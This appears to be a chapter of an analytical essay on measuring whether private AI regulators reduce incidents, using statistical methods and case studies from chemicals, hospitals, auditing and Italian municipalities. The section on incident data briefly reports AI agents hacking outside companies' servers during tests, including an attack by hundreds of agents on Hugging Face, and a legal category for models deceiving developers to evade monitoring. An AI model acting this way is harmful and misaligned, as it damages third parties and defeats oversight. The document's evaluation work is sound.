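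The method relies on the strong assumptions that examiners never report evasion that did not happen and that the data capture the differences between examiners' caseloads. If the best examiners get the worst evaders and the data don't reflect this, the model can attribute to skill what is due to evasion, or the reverse. The average detection rate is especially hard to estimate, since the same amount of detected evasion could result from much evasion and poor detection or from little evasion and good detection. In effect, the model measures detection relative to the best examiners in the data, and different versions put those examiners' detection rate anywhere from about 75 to over 90 percent. Examiners also seemed slightly worse at spotting inflated deductions than hidden income, which looked wrong to Feinstein because deductions leave a paper trail.

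For private AI regulators there is a further difficulty, because the regulator belongs in both equations. If effects are proportional, taking logarithms gives

effect on reports = effect on true incidents + effect on p.

For the diligent regulator in the table, that is 0.182 = −0.223 + 0.405. A government that has only the reports sees only the 0.182, and it would also get that figure if the regulator had prevented nothing and raised the share reported from 50 to 60 percent. Detection-controlled estimation is better suited to comparing inspectors within one regulator, especially if clients are assigned to them at random.

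Feinstein suggested fixing the overall level by giving a set of reference cases to examiners already known to be outstanding. A government could similarly plant artificial incidents in a sample of logs and count how many each regulator finds. This would measure detection directly, but real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones, and a regulator could still find an incident and not report it.

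### AI incident data in late 2026

The public databases mostly count incidents reported in the news. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. By late September 2026, the database had reached entry 1697, about a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Such abuse is serious, but it reveals little about whether an AI developer took proper care.

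The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles. In September it listed about 17,629 "incidents & hazards", including a warning from China's minister of state security about AI threats. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026. Yet the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share corrects for journalists' interest in AI, but not for how much people use it.

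Narrower collections have the same weakness. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used or probably used AI. Of these, 177 took place in 2026, up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. Its editors warn that the figures reflect what people noticed and wrote up, not what happened. Only 119 of the entries name the AI model, so most can't be linked to a developer or its regulator.

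Developers' own records contain far more incidents. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts, and some cases come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The industry's incidents therefore number in the hundreds or in the tens of thousands, depending on the threshold for counting them.

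Organizations also use different units when they count incidents. Anthropic treated four test runs that attacked the same company as one incident. The UK's AISI counted 19 separate actions by two models in its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The AI Incident Database files AISI's incident report under the same entry as news coverage of breaches by OpenAI and Anthropic agents.

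Legally required reports ought to be more consistent, but they cover very little. California's SB 53 makes developers of frontier models report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. As the law firm O’Melveny sets out, the term covers four kinds of event:

- access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury
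- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring

In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 AI agents took part in hacking another company's servers. A California official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. New York and Illinois have similar reporting requirements, and LawAI, which analyses AI law, found it far from clear whether the attack triggered any of the three states' laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California must still ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

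Outsiders will learn less about incidents than the state does. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised reports, and the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts the original reports from public records requests. Researchers would not be able to sort the incidents by regulator, as with the federal reports proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

These sources don't share a measure of exposure, and the choice of measure can obscure any difference between regulators. Anthropic's first review found 3 incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about 21 per million. Its last review found 4 in roughly 481 million transcripts, or less than 0.01 per million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower because most of the added transcripts came from work where such a break-in was much less likely. Agent-hours would be a better basis for comparing clients, but only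 if every developer counted them the same way and recorded what kind of work the agents were doing.

### Remedies and their limits

A government could have independent reviewers, rather than the regulator, look for incidents in a random sample of a client's logs. Researchers tried a similar back-check on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Suppose a client reports 60 incidents in a year, and the reviewers find 8 in a tenth of its agent-hours. That suggests a true total of 80, and a p of 75 percent. The sample is small, however, and the reviewers could easily have found 5 or 11 by chance, which would imply a total of 50 or 110. The reviewers will also miss some incidents, but if two teams search the same logs separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many both missed.

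Victims can also report incidents independently, but they don't always notice them. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its servers days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. But the first two organisations Anthropic reached about its break-ins had not noticed them.

A second remedy is to search equally hard among clients and comparison developers. If p is 75 percent in both groups, 80 true incidents among clients become 60 reports, and 100 among comparable developers become 75. The reports then show the correct 20 percent reduction, but the number of incidents prevented is still too low, at 15 instead of 20. The same approach works over time if developers keep their logs, because reviewers can run today's search on records from before the regulator arrived. In August, for example, Anthropic's staff discovered the January break-in from old transcripts.

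Reviewers who search equally hard for incidents at every developer may still not detect them at equal rates. A regulator may require its clients to keep fuller logs, so the same search will find more of their incidents. Developers without a regulator may also refuse to open their records. If they agree and the reviewers tell them what they found, they will fix the problems and no longer show what happens without oversight. Keeping the findings secret until the study ends would protect the comparison, but it would be hard to justify when people are at risk.

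The third option is to count only outcomes that are hard to miss. Some evidence for this comes from intensive-care patients with COVID-19. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* pooled studies that reported how many patients had CT scans for clots in the lungs. Differences in scanning accounted for 69 percent of the variation between studies in the rate of all lung clots. For clots outside the smallest branches of the lung's arteries, the figure was 14 percent and not statistically significant. Only 16 studies reported scan numbers, so the analysis could have missed a moderate link, but the rate of larger clots does seem to depend much less on how many patients are scanned.

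For AI, the equivalents might be deaths, large thefts or long failures of a public service. People would notice these under any regulator, but they might not notice that AI was involved. *AI Hacking Incidents* classes the use of AI as confirmed in only 146 of the 289 published attacks it covers. Severe outcomes are also rare, so a regulator with four clients could go years without one, whether its work was good or bad.

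## Comparing clients with similar developers

In the running example, regulator A assumed that its clients would have stayed at 20 incidents per million agent-hours without it, and the sceptic assumed they would have reached 12 anyway. A method called difference-in-differences gives a more defensible figure. It starts from the clients' own earlier rate and applies the change that took place among developers without the regulator:

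effect = (clients after − clients before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

The comparison group here is the four developers not yet overseen, whose rate fell from 18 to 12. So

effect = (12 − 20) − (12 − 18) = −8 − (−6) = −2.

The estimated counterfactual is 20 − 6 = 14. A's clients ended up 2 below that, a reduction of about 14 percent, compared with the 40 percent A had advertised.

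In the sum of effects used earlier, subtracting each group's earlier rate from its later one removes the developer effect, a(i). Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the time effect, b(t), because both groups share it. That leaves

c + (change in clients' noise − change in comparison group's noise).

The estimate equals A's contribution, c, only if the bracketed expression is zero. This means that without the regulator, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The groups can start from different rates, but the assumption fails if one has its own reason to improve faster, such as a client deciding independently of the regulator to double its safety budget.

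### Why the same figures give two answers

If effects are proportional, the same four numbers give a different result. The comparison group's rate fell to 12/18 = 0.667 of its earlier level, and the clients' rate fell to 12/20 = 0.60. Dividing the clients' ratio by the comparison group's gives 0.60/0.667 = 0.90, so A reduced incidents by 10 percent. The counterfactual is 20 × 0.667 = 13.3 instead of 14.

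The answers differ because the groups started from different rates. The comparison group's fall of 6 is a third of its starting rate of 18, but the same fall would be only 30 percent of the clients' 20. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the clients' rate without A would have fallen by 6, to 14, or by a third, to 13.3. Parallel trends can hold on both the absolute and proportional scales only if the groups start at the same rate or the comparison group's rate does not change, and neither is true here.

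The better scale depends on why the comparison group improved. If everyone copied a defence that blocks a third of attacks, the ratio is right. If a shared supplier fixed a fault that had been causing 6 incidents per million agent-hours at every developer, the subtraction is right. Usually there will be some of both, in unknown proportions.

In the running example, the choice between levels and ratios changes only the size of the effect, but in other cases it can change the sign. Suppose the incident rate falls from 40 to 28 among a regulator's clients and from 20 to 10 in the comparison group. In levels, the effect is −12 − (−10) = −2, so the regulator seems to have reduced incidents. In ratios, it is 0.70/0.50 = 1.40, so the regulator seems to have raised incidents by 40 percent. A licensing authority should therefore choose the scale before it sees the results. It should also prefer comparison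 developers whose starting rates are close to the clients', because the two scales then nearly agree.

### What earlier trends can reveal

Nobody can check directly whether the groups would have moved in parallel after oversight began. The usual substitute is to check whether they did so before. Suppose that figures are available for one more year:

| Group | Two years before | Year before | First year under A |
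|---|---|---|---|
| Clients of A | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Developers not yet overseen | 20 | 18 | 12 |

The clients were already improving by 2 more than the other developers before A arrived. They also improved by 2 more in A's first year, so if that advantage would have continued without A, A contributed nothing.

Suppose that two years earlier, the clients had been at 23 and the others at 21. Both groups then fell by 3 before A arrived, which makes the estimate of −2 more believable. But this hardly helps in choosing a scale, because the trends are also nearly parallel in ratios, with the clients falling to 0.87 of their earlier rate and the others to 0.86.

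A longer history can reveal regression to the mean. If the clients' figures had matched other developers' for three years and then jumped in the year before they hired A, much of the later fall was probably a return to normal. The history can also show that clients began preparing before the official start, in which case the analyst should count from the day the clients learned oversight was coming.

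Similar earlier trends do not rule out another change that happened at the same time as the oversight. A board alarmed by a lawsuit may hire a regulator and a new head of safety in the same month. Even if clients and similar developers had followed the same trend for ten years before that, a difference-in-differences estimate of the regulator's effect would still include the effect of the new head's work. When rates are noisy, a real difference in earlier trends may also go unnoticed.

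### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme, shows how much a comparison group can change a judgement of whether a programme worked. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt ten principles and over 100 management practices, but the codes set no required level of emissions. Companies assessed their own progress with no required outside check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. In roughly the programme's first years, the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half, which supporters could have presented as a success.

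*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared chemical companies in the programme with those outside it. It used the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

One difference-in-differences analysis compares the percentage by which members and non-members of the association cut their emissions each year. Before 1990, the two groups were cutting emissions at about the same pace. From 1990, the yearly cut grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 points among members, so the programme is estimated to have made members' yearly cut 9 points smaller. Because the outcome is a rate of change, the comparison allows the groups to have been improving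 at different speeds. It assumes only that those speeds would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

In another analysis, King and Lenox measured how clean each company was for its size and line of business. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time. That test is weak because only the few companies that joined or left during those years provide evidence about the programme's effect.

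Responsible Care's members were larger and better known than typical companies, worked in dirtier branches of the industry, and polluted more than others in the same branch. For that reason alone, comparing emission levels would have made the program look bad. Dirty companies also usually improve faster, because they have more easy cuts available and some only look dirty after one unusually bad year. King and Lenox adjusted for this, and members still improved no faster than non-members.

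They were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start and leave them less real pollution to cut. The programme might also have put pressure on companies outside it by drawing public attention to them. In that case, the non-members improved because of Responsible Care, so they were a poor guide to what would have happened without it. Either explanation could account for the −9, but neither gives much reason to think that joining made members cut emissions faster.

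Regulators that can lose their licence and have power over their clients might do better. King and Lenox suspected that the programme failed for lack of punishment by well-informed outsiders, and cited the nuclear industry's self-regulation, where a government agency could step in. One failed programme and one apparently successful one can suggest that explanation but not establish it. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

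### Adjusting for what clients do

King and Lenox did not compare a maker of industrial gases directly with a maker of synthetic fibres, which emits far more. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, then measured how far the plant was above or below the prediction. For AI agents, the simplest equivalent is to calculate incident rates for each kind of task and hold the mix of tasks constant. Suppose that this is what lies behind the fall among A's clients:

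| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million agent-hours making payments | 50 | 36 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours drafting documents | 5 | 4 |
| Share of hours spent on payments | one third | one quarter |
| Overall rate | 20 | 12 |

At the old mix of tasks, the later rate would have been 36 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3, or about 14.7, so only 5.3 of the fall of 8 came from safer agents. If the comparison group's mix stayed the same, its fall of 6 came entirely from safer agents, and the difference-in-differences estimate changes from −2 to +0.7. A now seems to have had a slightly harmful effect.

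Correcting for the change in mix is right if customers wanted fewer payments. But if A told its clients to keep their agents away from payments, A caused the change, and it should not be held constant, for the same reason that induced effort should not be. Adjusting only for the mix before A arrived avoids removing this part of A's effect, but later changes in demand will then distort the result.

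Regression adjustment extends the idea to many characteristics at once. It estimates how incident rates vary with characteristics such as company size and type of product, then compares clients with other developers after subtracting the predicted differences. This requires many developers. The running example has only eight developers across the two groups, and so only eight changes in incident rate. A regression with an average change, a regulator effect and six characteristics would fit all eight changes perfectly, even if the numbers were random.

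### Hospitals with private accreditors and state inspectors

American hospitals provide far more cases for this comparison, under an arrangement quite close to a regulatory market. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, a hospital needs approval from either a state inspection agency or a government-authorised private accreditor. About three quarters of hospitals pay for a private accreditor. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, has more than 80 percent of the accreditation market.

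*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The study covered 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. It adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, ownership, teaching role and location. It also compared hospitals within the same region.

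| Outcome | Privately accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the study's tests, and one favoured private accreditation while the other went against it. Lam and colleagues' conclusion that private accreditation was not associated with lower mortality is a little too strong. For medical conditions, the estimated difference was 4 deaths per 1,000 admissions in favour of private accreditation, and the data were compatible with anything from 1 to 8. This difference missed the study's threshold for significance,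 which was strict because the researchers were testing four results at once. A reduction of that size would matter to patients if accreditation caused it.

It is hard to say whether accreditation caused it, because the two groups were so different. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds and 62 percent were rural, compared with 34 and 10 percent of the Joint Commission's clients. Both groups included many small hospitals, so the comparison has some basis there. But only four state-inspected hospitals had 400 beds or more, compared with 446 privately accredited ones. The adjusted figures for hospitals of that size therefore depend almost entirely on assuming that what holds at small hospitals also holds at large ones.

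The study also had no measurements from before the hospitals chose their inspectors, so it could not use difference-in-differences to subtract earlier differences. Lam and colleagues argued that richer hospitals probably choose private accreditation, which should have made accreditation look better than it is. That bias would make the weak results stronger evidence against the accreditors. However, large hospitals may receive sicker patients than billing records show, which would bias the comparison the other way.

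Porter reported in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* that the Joint Commission had issued a formal rebuttal blaming methodological flaws. In a column responding to the study, Pellegrini (2019) cited a tally of 170 statistical studies of accreditation and certification, of which 79 percent had favourable results and 2 percent had negative ones. A review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, likewise found 15 studies that reported better patient outcomes, 5 that reported no benefit and none that reported overall harm. Counting studies does not remove a bias that they share. If better-run hospitals are more likely to seek accreditation, most studies that compare accredited hospitals with others will favour accreditation whether it works or not.

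Studying the same hospitals over time avoids part of that problem. A South Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, found that fewer patients died within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke after their hospitals gained accreditation. But this before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of accreditation from any general improvement in treatment.

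Lam and colleagues also compared the Joint Commission's clients with those of other private accreditors, which is like comparing regulators A and B. Medical death rates were 10.1 and 10.3 percent, and no difference in deaths or readmissions was statistically significant. This comparison is useful to a hospital choosing among accreditors, and it's probably more trustworthy than the comparison with state inspection because the hospitals were more alike. However, it cannot show whether any of the accreditors saved lives.

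### Matching and the largest audit firms

When two groups of companies are very different, an analyst can use matching, which discards companies that have no counterpart in the other group, instead of relying on a regression to adjust for the differences. In the most common form of matching, the analyst estimates each company's propensity score, which is the probability that a company with its characteristics would be a client of the regulator. The analyst then pairs each client with a non-client that has a similar score.

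Accounting researchers have argued for years about what matching similar companies reveals. Companies hire and pay their own auditors, and clients of the four largest audit firms, the Big 4, tend to have more reliable accounts. The audits may make the accounts more reliable, or companies that already report reliably may choose Big 4 auditors. *On controlling for misstatement risk* explains that published accounts reflect both the client's own reporting and the audit, so researchers can't separate the two using the quality of the accounts alone.

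Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011), in *Can Big 4 versus non-Big 4 differences in audit-quality proxies be attributed...*, studied American companies from 1988 to 2006. They used three indirect measures of audit quality:

- unexplained accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on accounting judgements and that a statistical model cannot account for
- the cost of equity, which is the return investors demand for holding the company's shares
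- the accuracy of analysts' profit forecasts

They estimated the Big 4's advantage across all companies, using regression to adjust for client characteristics, and again among matched companies only. Cready (2020), in *The “Big N” Audit Quality Kerfuffle*, worked out the range of effects compatible with each result at the usual 95 percent level:

| Advantage of Big 4 clients | All companies | Matched companies |
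|---|---|---|
| Lower unexplained accruals, % of assets | 1.79 (1.38 to 2.20) | 0.18 (−0.30 to 0.66) |
| Lower cost of equity, percentage points | 0.37 (0.03 to 0.71) | 0.21 (−0.20 to 0.62) |
| More accurate forecasts, index | 0.0042 (0.0007 to 0.0077) | 0.0031 (−0.0009 to 0.0070) |

All three advantages were statistically significant before matching, but none was afterwards. Lawrence and colleagues concluded that the differences largely reflected the clients' characteristics. Many later papers cited this as evidence that the Big 4 had no real effect.

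Cready objects that an estimate can lose its statistical significance without changing much. The full samples were three to nine times larger than the matched ones, so the matched estimates were less precise. If the true advantage in the cost of equity were 0.30 percentage points, as an earlier study had estimated, the matched sample would have had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting it. The advantage in forecast accuracy shrank by only a quarter after matching. Only the result for accruals fell by clearly more than chance would explain, but its starting figure of 1.79 was odd, since an earlier study had found 0.2, also without matching.

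Matching also involves many small decisions, such as which characteristics to include and how close a pair must be. In *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017) tried random combinations of these choices and kept those that made the two groups similar on the measured characteristics. Most combinations supported a large-auditor effect on most of their four measures of quality. According to Cready, Lawrence and colleagues replied that matching had still cut the estimated effect on accruals by 61 to 83 percent in these new results. Both findings can be true, because an effect can shrink a lot and still be real.

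More careful matching wouldn't settle the matter, because it can balance only what researchers measure. Cready adds that it may make hidden selection worse. Matching on size discards very large companies, which almost have to use a Big 4 auditor, and very small ones, which rarely would. The mid-sized companies that remain can choose freely, and their reasons for choosing an auditor may be related to how honest their accounts are.

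*Do Big 4 Auditors Enhance Audit Quality?* (Chen, Krishnan and colleagues, 2020) used Chinese data on companies' accounts from before the audit, which researchers normally can't see. The Big 4's clients already had better accounts at that stage, and the Big 4's advantage disappeared once the study controlled for this. This is strong evidence of selection, though perhaps not quite as strong as it looks, because a company that expects a demanding auditor may prepare cleaner accounts in the first place. That extra effort would be part of the auditor's contribution.

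Other researchers studied companies that changed auditor without choosing to. *Big N Auditors and Audit Quality* (2019) identified 331 companies that moved to a large audit firm because it had taken over their old one. In a difference-in-differences analysis, these companies' audit quality improved after the move, while mergers among smaller audit firms had little effect. This makes it much harder to argue that large firms' whole advantage came from which clients chose them, although the large firms chose which rivals to buy and may have wanted those with promising clients.

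*How Big-4 Firms Improve Audit Quality* followed private companies that kept the same individual auditor when that auditor moved from a smaller firm to a Big 4 firm. It found evidence of both selection and real improvement. The Big 4 had recruited auditors who were already better than their colleagues, and the audits then improved further as those auditors learned and faced stronger incentives and monitoring. For these companies, only the further improvement counts as the Big 4 firm's contribution.

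These studies suggest that a good part of the Big 4's apparent advantage comes from differences in their clients, and that some of it probably comes from the auditors themselves. Their estimates of the proportions differ, even with thousands of companies to study.

A government matching AI developers would have far fewer companies to compare. Five yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a company trains its own models or sells to banks, define 32 types of developer, but the running example has only eight developers to compare, so most clients would have no match. If the analyst drops those clients, the estimate describes only the remaining ones, and the missing clients may be the largest companies with the most dangerous products. Propensity scores don't solve this because, with so few developers, a handful of characteristics will often perfectly predict which ones are the regulator's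 clients, leaving no client and non-client with similar scores.

AI regulators could copy the Chinese measurement. An independent laboratory could run the same safety tests on each developer's systems before the developer chose a regulator. Later analysts would then have a direct measure of how safe each regulator's clients were before it began regulating them.

### Blending other developers

If no single developer resembles a client, a mixture of several might. The method of synthetic control assigns weights to the developers in the comparison group, usually positive and adding up to one, so that the blend reproduces the client's incident rate in the years before oversight. The blend's later rate is then the estimated counterfactual. Here is an invented case with one client and two other developers, P and Q:

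| | Three years before | Two years before | Year before | First year under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Q | 20 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Half P, half Q | 30 | 24 | 20 | 15 |
| Client of A | 30 | 24 | 20 | 12 |

The average of P and Q matched the client exactly for three years, although neither was much like the client on its own. The average then fell to 15 and the client's figure fell to 12, so the estimated effect of A is −3.

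A good match over many years makes it more likely that the blend shares whatever drives the client's rate. A match over only three years is weaker evidence. With four developers to blend, the analyst can vary three weights freely, which is often enough to reproduce three past figures by coincidence. Such a blend may have matched chance variation in the client's rate, and it can diverge from that rate as soon as the matching period ends. The analyst could guard against this with monthly figures, but serious incidents at a single developer are too rare for monthly rates to mean much.

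The method also fails when the client's incident rate is higher or lower than every other developer's, because an average of their rates must fall between the lowest and the highest. If A's client is the only company whose agents control power stations, and it has the highest incident rate, no average of the others will match it. Allowing negative weights would produce a numerical match, but the analyst would then be extrapolating, as Lam and colleagues had to do for large hospitals.

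One company can spoil even a good blend. If P has half the weight and replaces its main model in the year A starts work, half of the counterfactual reflects that change. One such change would hardly matter in a blend of hundreds of ordinary companies, but with AI developers the analyst would have to find out what happened at P and decide whether to leave P out, preferably without knowing how the decision changes A's score.

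Comparing units smaller than whole companies would help with some of this. King and Lenox got closer comparisons by working with individual plants. Researchers could likewise compare an AI regulator's clients with other developers product by product, matching payment agents with payment agents even when the companies that make them have little else in common. But four products from one developer share the same managers and often the same underlying model, so they provide much less evidence than products from four separate developers.

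## Using different start dates of oversight, and spillovers between developers

Under a compulsory law, every developer eventually has a regulator. But if oversight starts on different dates for different developers, which economists call staggered adoption, those still waiting can serve as a comparison for those that have started. A developer whose oversight begins in 2029 provides evidence of what would have happened without oversight in 2028, and then becomes a regulator's client itself.

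Developers still waiting for oversight to start are usually a better comparison group than companies below a law's size threshold, because they are likely to be similar in size and business to the regulator's current clients. But the comparison ends once their own oversight starts. The Illinois audit requirement doesn't allow this comparison, because every large developer starts on the same day. If Illinois had instead brought developers in one group at a time over three years, evaluators could have made the comparison for two years.

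### How the standard regression goes wrong

For a long time, researchers whose data had several start dates ran a single regression with two-way fixed effects. This is the sum of effects described earlier, with one constant for each developer, one for each period, and a single number, c, for the regulator's effect. The method works well if the effect is the same at every developer and in every year, but its estimate of c can be badly wrong if the effect grows with time.

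Suppose regulator A starts overseeing an early group of developers in year 2 and a late group of the same size in year 3. For simplicity, nothing else changes, so without A the early group would have stayed at 20 incidents per million agent-hours and the late group at 18. Regulator A prevents 2 incidents per million agent-hours in its first year with a client and 4 in its second, because by then it knows the client's systems.

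| Group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (A starts in year 2) | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Late (A starts in year 3) | 18 | 18 | 16 |

Between years 1 and 2, the early group's rate fell by 2 while the late group's stayed the same. The difference is −2, which is correct. Between years 2 and 3, the late group's rate fell by 2 because A had arrived. The early group's rate also fell by 2, because A's effect there grew from −2 to −4. If an analyst uses the early group as the comparison for the late one, the result is

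−2 − (−2) = 0,

although oversight is working at every developer. The calculation mistakes A's growing success with its early clients for an industry trend and subtracts it.

The two-way regression gives the two comparisons equal weight here and estimates an effect of −1. That is half the true effect in any client's first year and a quarter of the true effect in the early group's second year.

Andrew Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, proved that the regression's estimate is always a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two stretches of time. Some of these compare clients with developers that never have a regulator, and some compare early starters with developers still waiting for one. The problem comes from the rest, which compare late starters with developers that already have a regulator. The weights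 add up to one and depend on the size of the groups and on when oversight starts. A group that starts near the middle of the period studied gets more weight than one that starts near either end, so adding another year of data can change the estimate even if the regulator's work is the same.

The same −1 can also be written in terms of the true effects:

1 × (−2) − ½ × (−4) + ½ × (−2) = −1

The terms are the early group's effect in year 2, its effect in year 3, and the late group's effect in year 3. The early group's effect in year 3, its second year of oversight, has a negative weight, so the more incidents A prevents there, the less effective it appears. If A had prevented 8 incidents in that group that year instead of 4, the regression would have given +1. A licensing authority would have concluded that A was causing incidents when it had prevented them at every client.

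If the effects fade instead of growing, the early clients' rates rise again, which makes the late group's fall look larger than it was. Existing clients are a harmless comparison only when the effect stays constant after it begins. Researchers can use Goodman-Bacon's decomposition to check how much of an estimate comes from comparisons with existing clients.

### Using only developers that are still waiting

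The remedy is to stop using existing clients as a comparison. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each starting group in each period. For a group g in year t,

effect(g, t) = (g's rate in year t − g's rate in the year before A started) − (the change over the same years among developers still waiting in year t).

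If the example includes a third group, which stays at 15 throughout because A does not reach it until year 4, the analyst can estimate both effects correctly. In year 3, the early group's effect is (16 − 20) − (15 − 15) = −4, and the late group's is (16 − 18) − (15 − 15) = −2. The analyst can then average effects by how long A has overseen each client, which gives −2 for the first year and −4 for the second.

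Without the third group, the method still gives an estimate of −2 for the early group in year 2, but it gives no estimate for year 3 because every developer is under oversight by then. An authority is better off with no estimate for that year than with one based on a bad comparison.

A stacked design follows the same principle. The analyst builds a separate dataset for each start date, containing the developers that start then and those still waiting, lines the datasets up by time since the start, and fits a single regression to all of them. A waiting developer can appear in several datasets, so the analyst must not treat its appearances as independent evidence. A plain regression on the stack can also weight the groups incorrectly. *Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (Coady Wing, Seth Freedman and Alex Hollingsworth, 2024) describes this problem and derives weights that correct it.

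*Difference-in-Differences Designs: A Practitioner's Guide* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) recommends first deciding which effect matters, then stating the assumptions needed to estimate it, and only then choosing a method. Deciding which effect matters includes choosing how to weight the average across developers. Suppose that A prevents 4 incidents per million agent-hours at each of three small developers and none at a fourth, which accounts for 97 percent of the hours. The average effect is −3 incidents per million agent-hours if each developer counts equally, but −0.12 if developers are weighted by their hours. The equally weighted average may describe A's work more fairly, but the public's safety depends on the average weighted by hours.

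### Anticipation and chosen start dates

These methods still fail if developers change their behaviour before oversight begins. Suppose the late group knows that A will arrive in year 3, so it hires testers in year 2 and its rate falls from 18 to 17. The estimate for the early group in year 2 becomes −2 − (−1) = −1, which is half of A's true effect. If the late group instead rushes out risky products before oversight begins and its rate rises to 19, the estimate becomes −2 − 1 = −3, which overstates A's effect. An analyst who knows roughly when developers start preparing can drop them from the comparison group at that point, but this shortens the comparison.

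Start dates that developers choose are a bigger problem. A company that hires a regulator after a run of accidents will probably improve anyway, through regression to the mean. One that signs up just before it launches a more dangerous product will make the regulator look harmful. In either case, the clients' accident rates would not have moved in parallel with those of the waiting developers even without the regulator, and excluding existing clients from the comparison does not fix this. Ideally, start dates depend on something unrelated to safety, such as when an old contract expires.

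### The reform of Italy's municipal auditors

Italy came close to this ideal when it changed how towns get their auditors. An independent accountant, or a board of three in larger towns, has to review every municipality's budget. Until the reform, the municipal council appointed these auditors for three years and could reappoint them once. Mayors controlled a majority on the council, so in practice they chose their own auditors.

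In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this system with a random draw from a list of qualified accountants. The draws began in December 2012, but each municipality kept its existing auditor until that auditor's term ended. The end dates varied for historical reasons, and mayors could not change them, so the new auditors arrived at different times between 2012 and 2015.

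Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used these dates to estimate the effect of the change in 5,603 municipalities, with budget data from 2007 to 2015. Her stacked design used a separate dataset for each group that switched in 2012, 2013 or 2014, and compared that group with municipalities that had not yet switched. The municipalities that switched in 2015 served only as a comparison, because no others were left to compare them with after they switched.

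The draw broke many personal ties. The share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31 percent before the reform to less than 1 percent afterwards. The share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 percent to 1 percent, and the share who served a second term fell from 57 percent to 1 percent.

Municipal finances improved as soon as the new auditors arrived, and the improvement lasted through their three-year terms. Debt repayments rose by about 9 percent, and net surpluses rose by 8 percent, or €16 per resident. Municipalities did not cut spending. Their revenue from the local property tax rose by over 20 percent because they taxed more property, not because they raised tax rates. The effects were larger where more buildings had gone undeclared.

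The auditors did not collect any of this tax. They advised on collection and reported to a national court that could reprimand municipalities, but the municipalities had to find the missing buildings. Vannutelli found that the municipalities invested more in their own administration after the switch. The auditors induced this effort, so its results count as part of their contribution.

The evidence that the reform caused the improvement is strong. The groups had followed similar trends before they switched. Larger municipalities were slightly more likely to switch early, so Vannutelli allowed towns of different sizes to follow different trends. The national government also passed the reform in an austerity package that included a temporary extension of the property tax to owner-occupied homes in 2012. The package would have made a before-and-after comparison unreliable, but it affected all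 the municipalities at the same time, while the auditors arrived in stages. The results also held up under Callaway and Sant'Anna's method.

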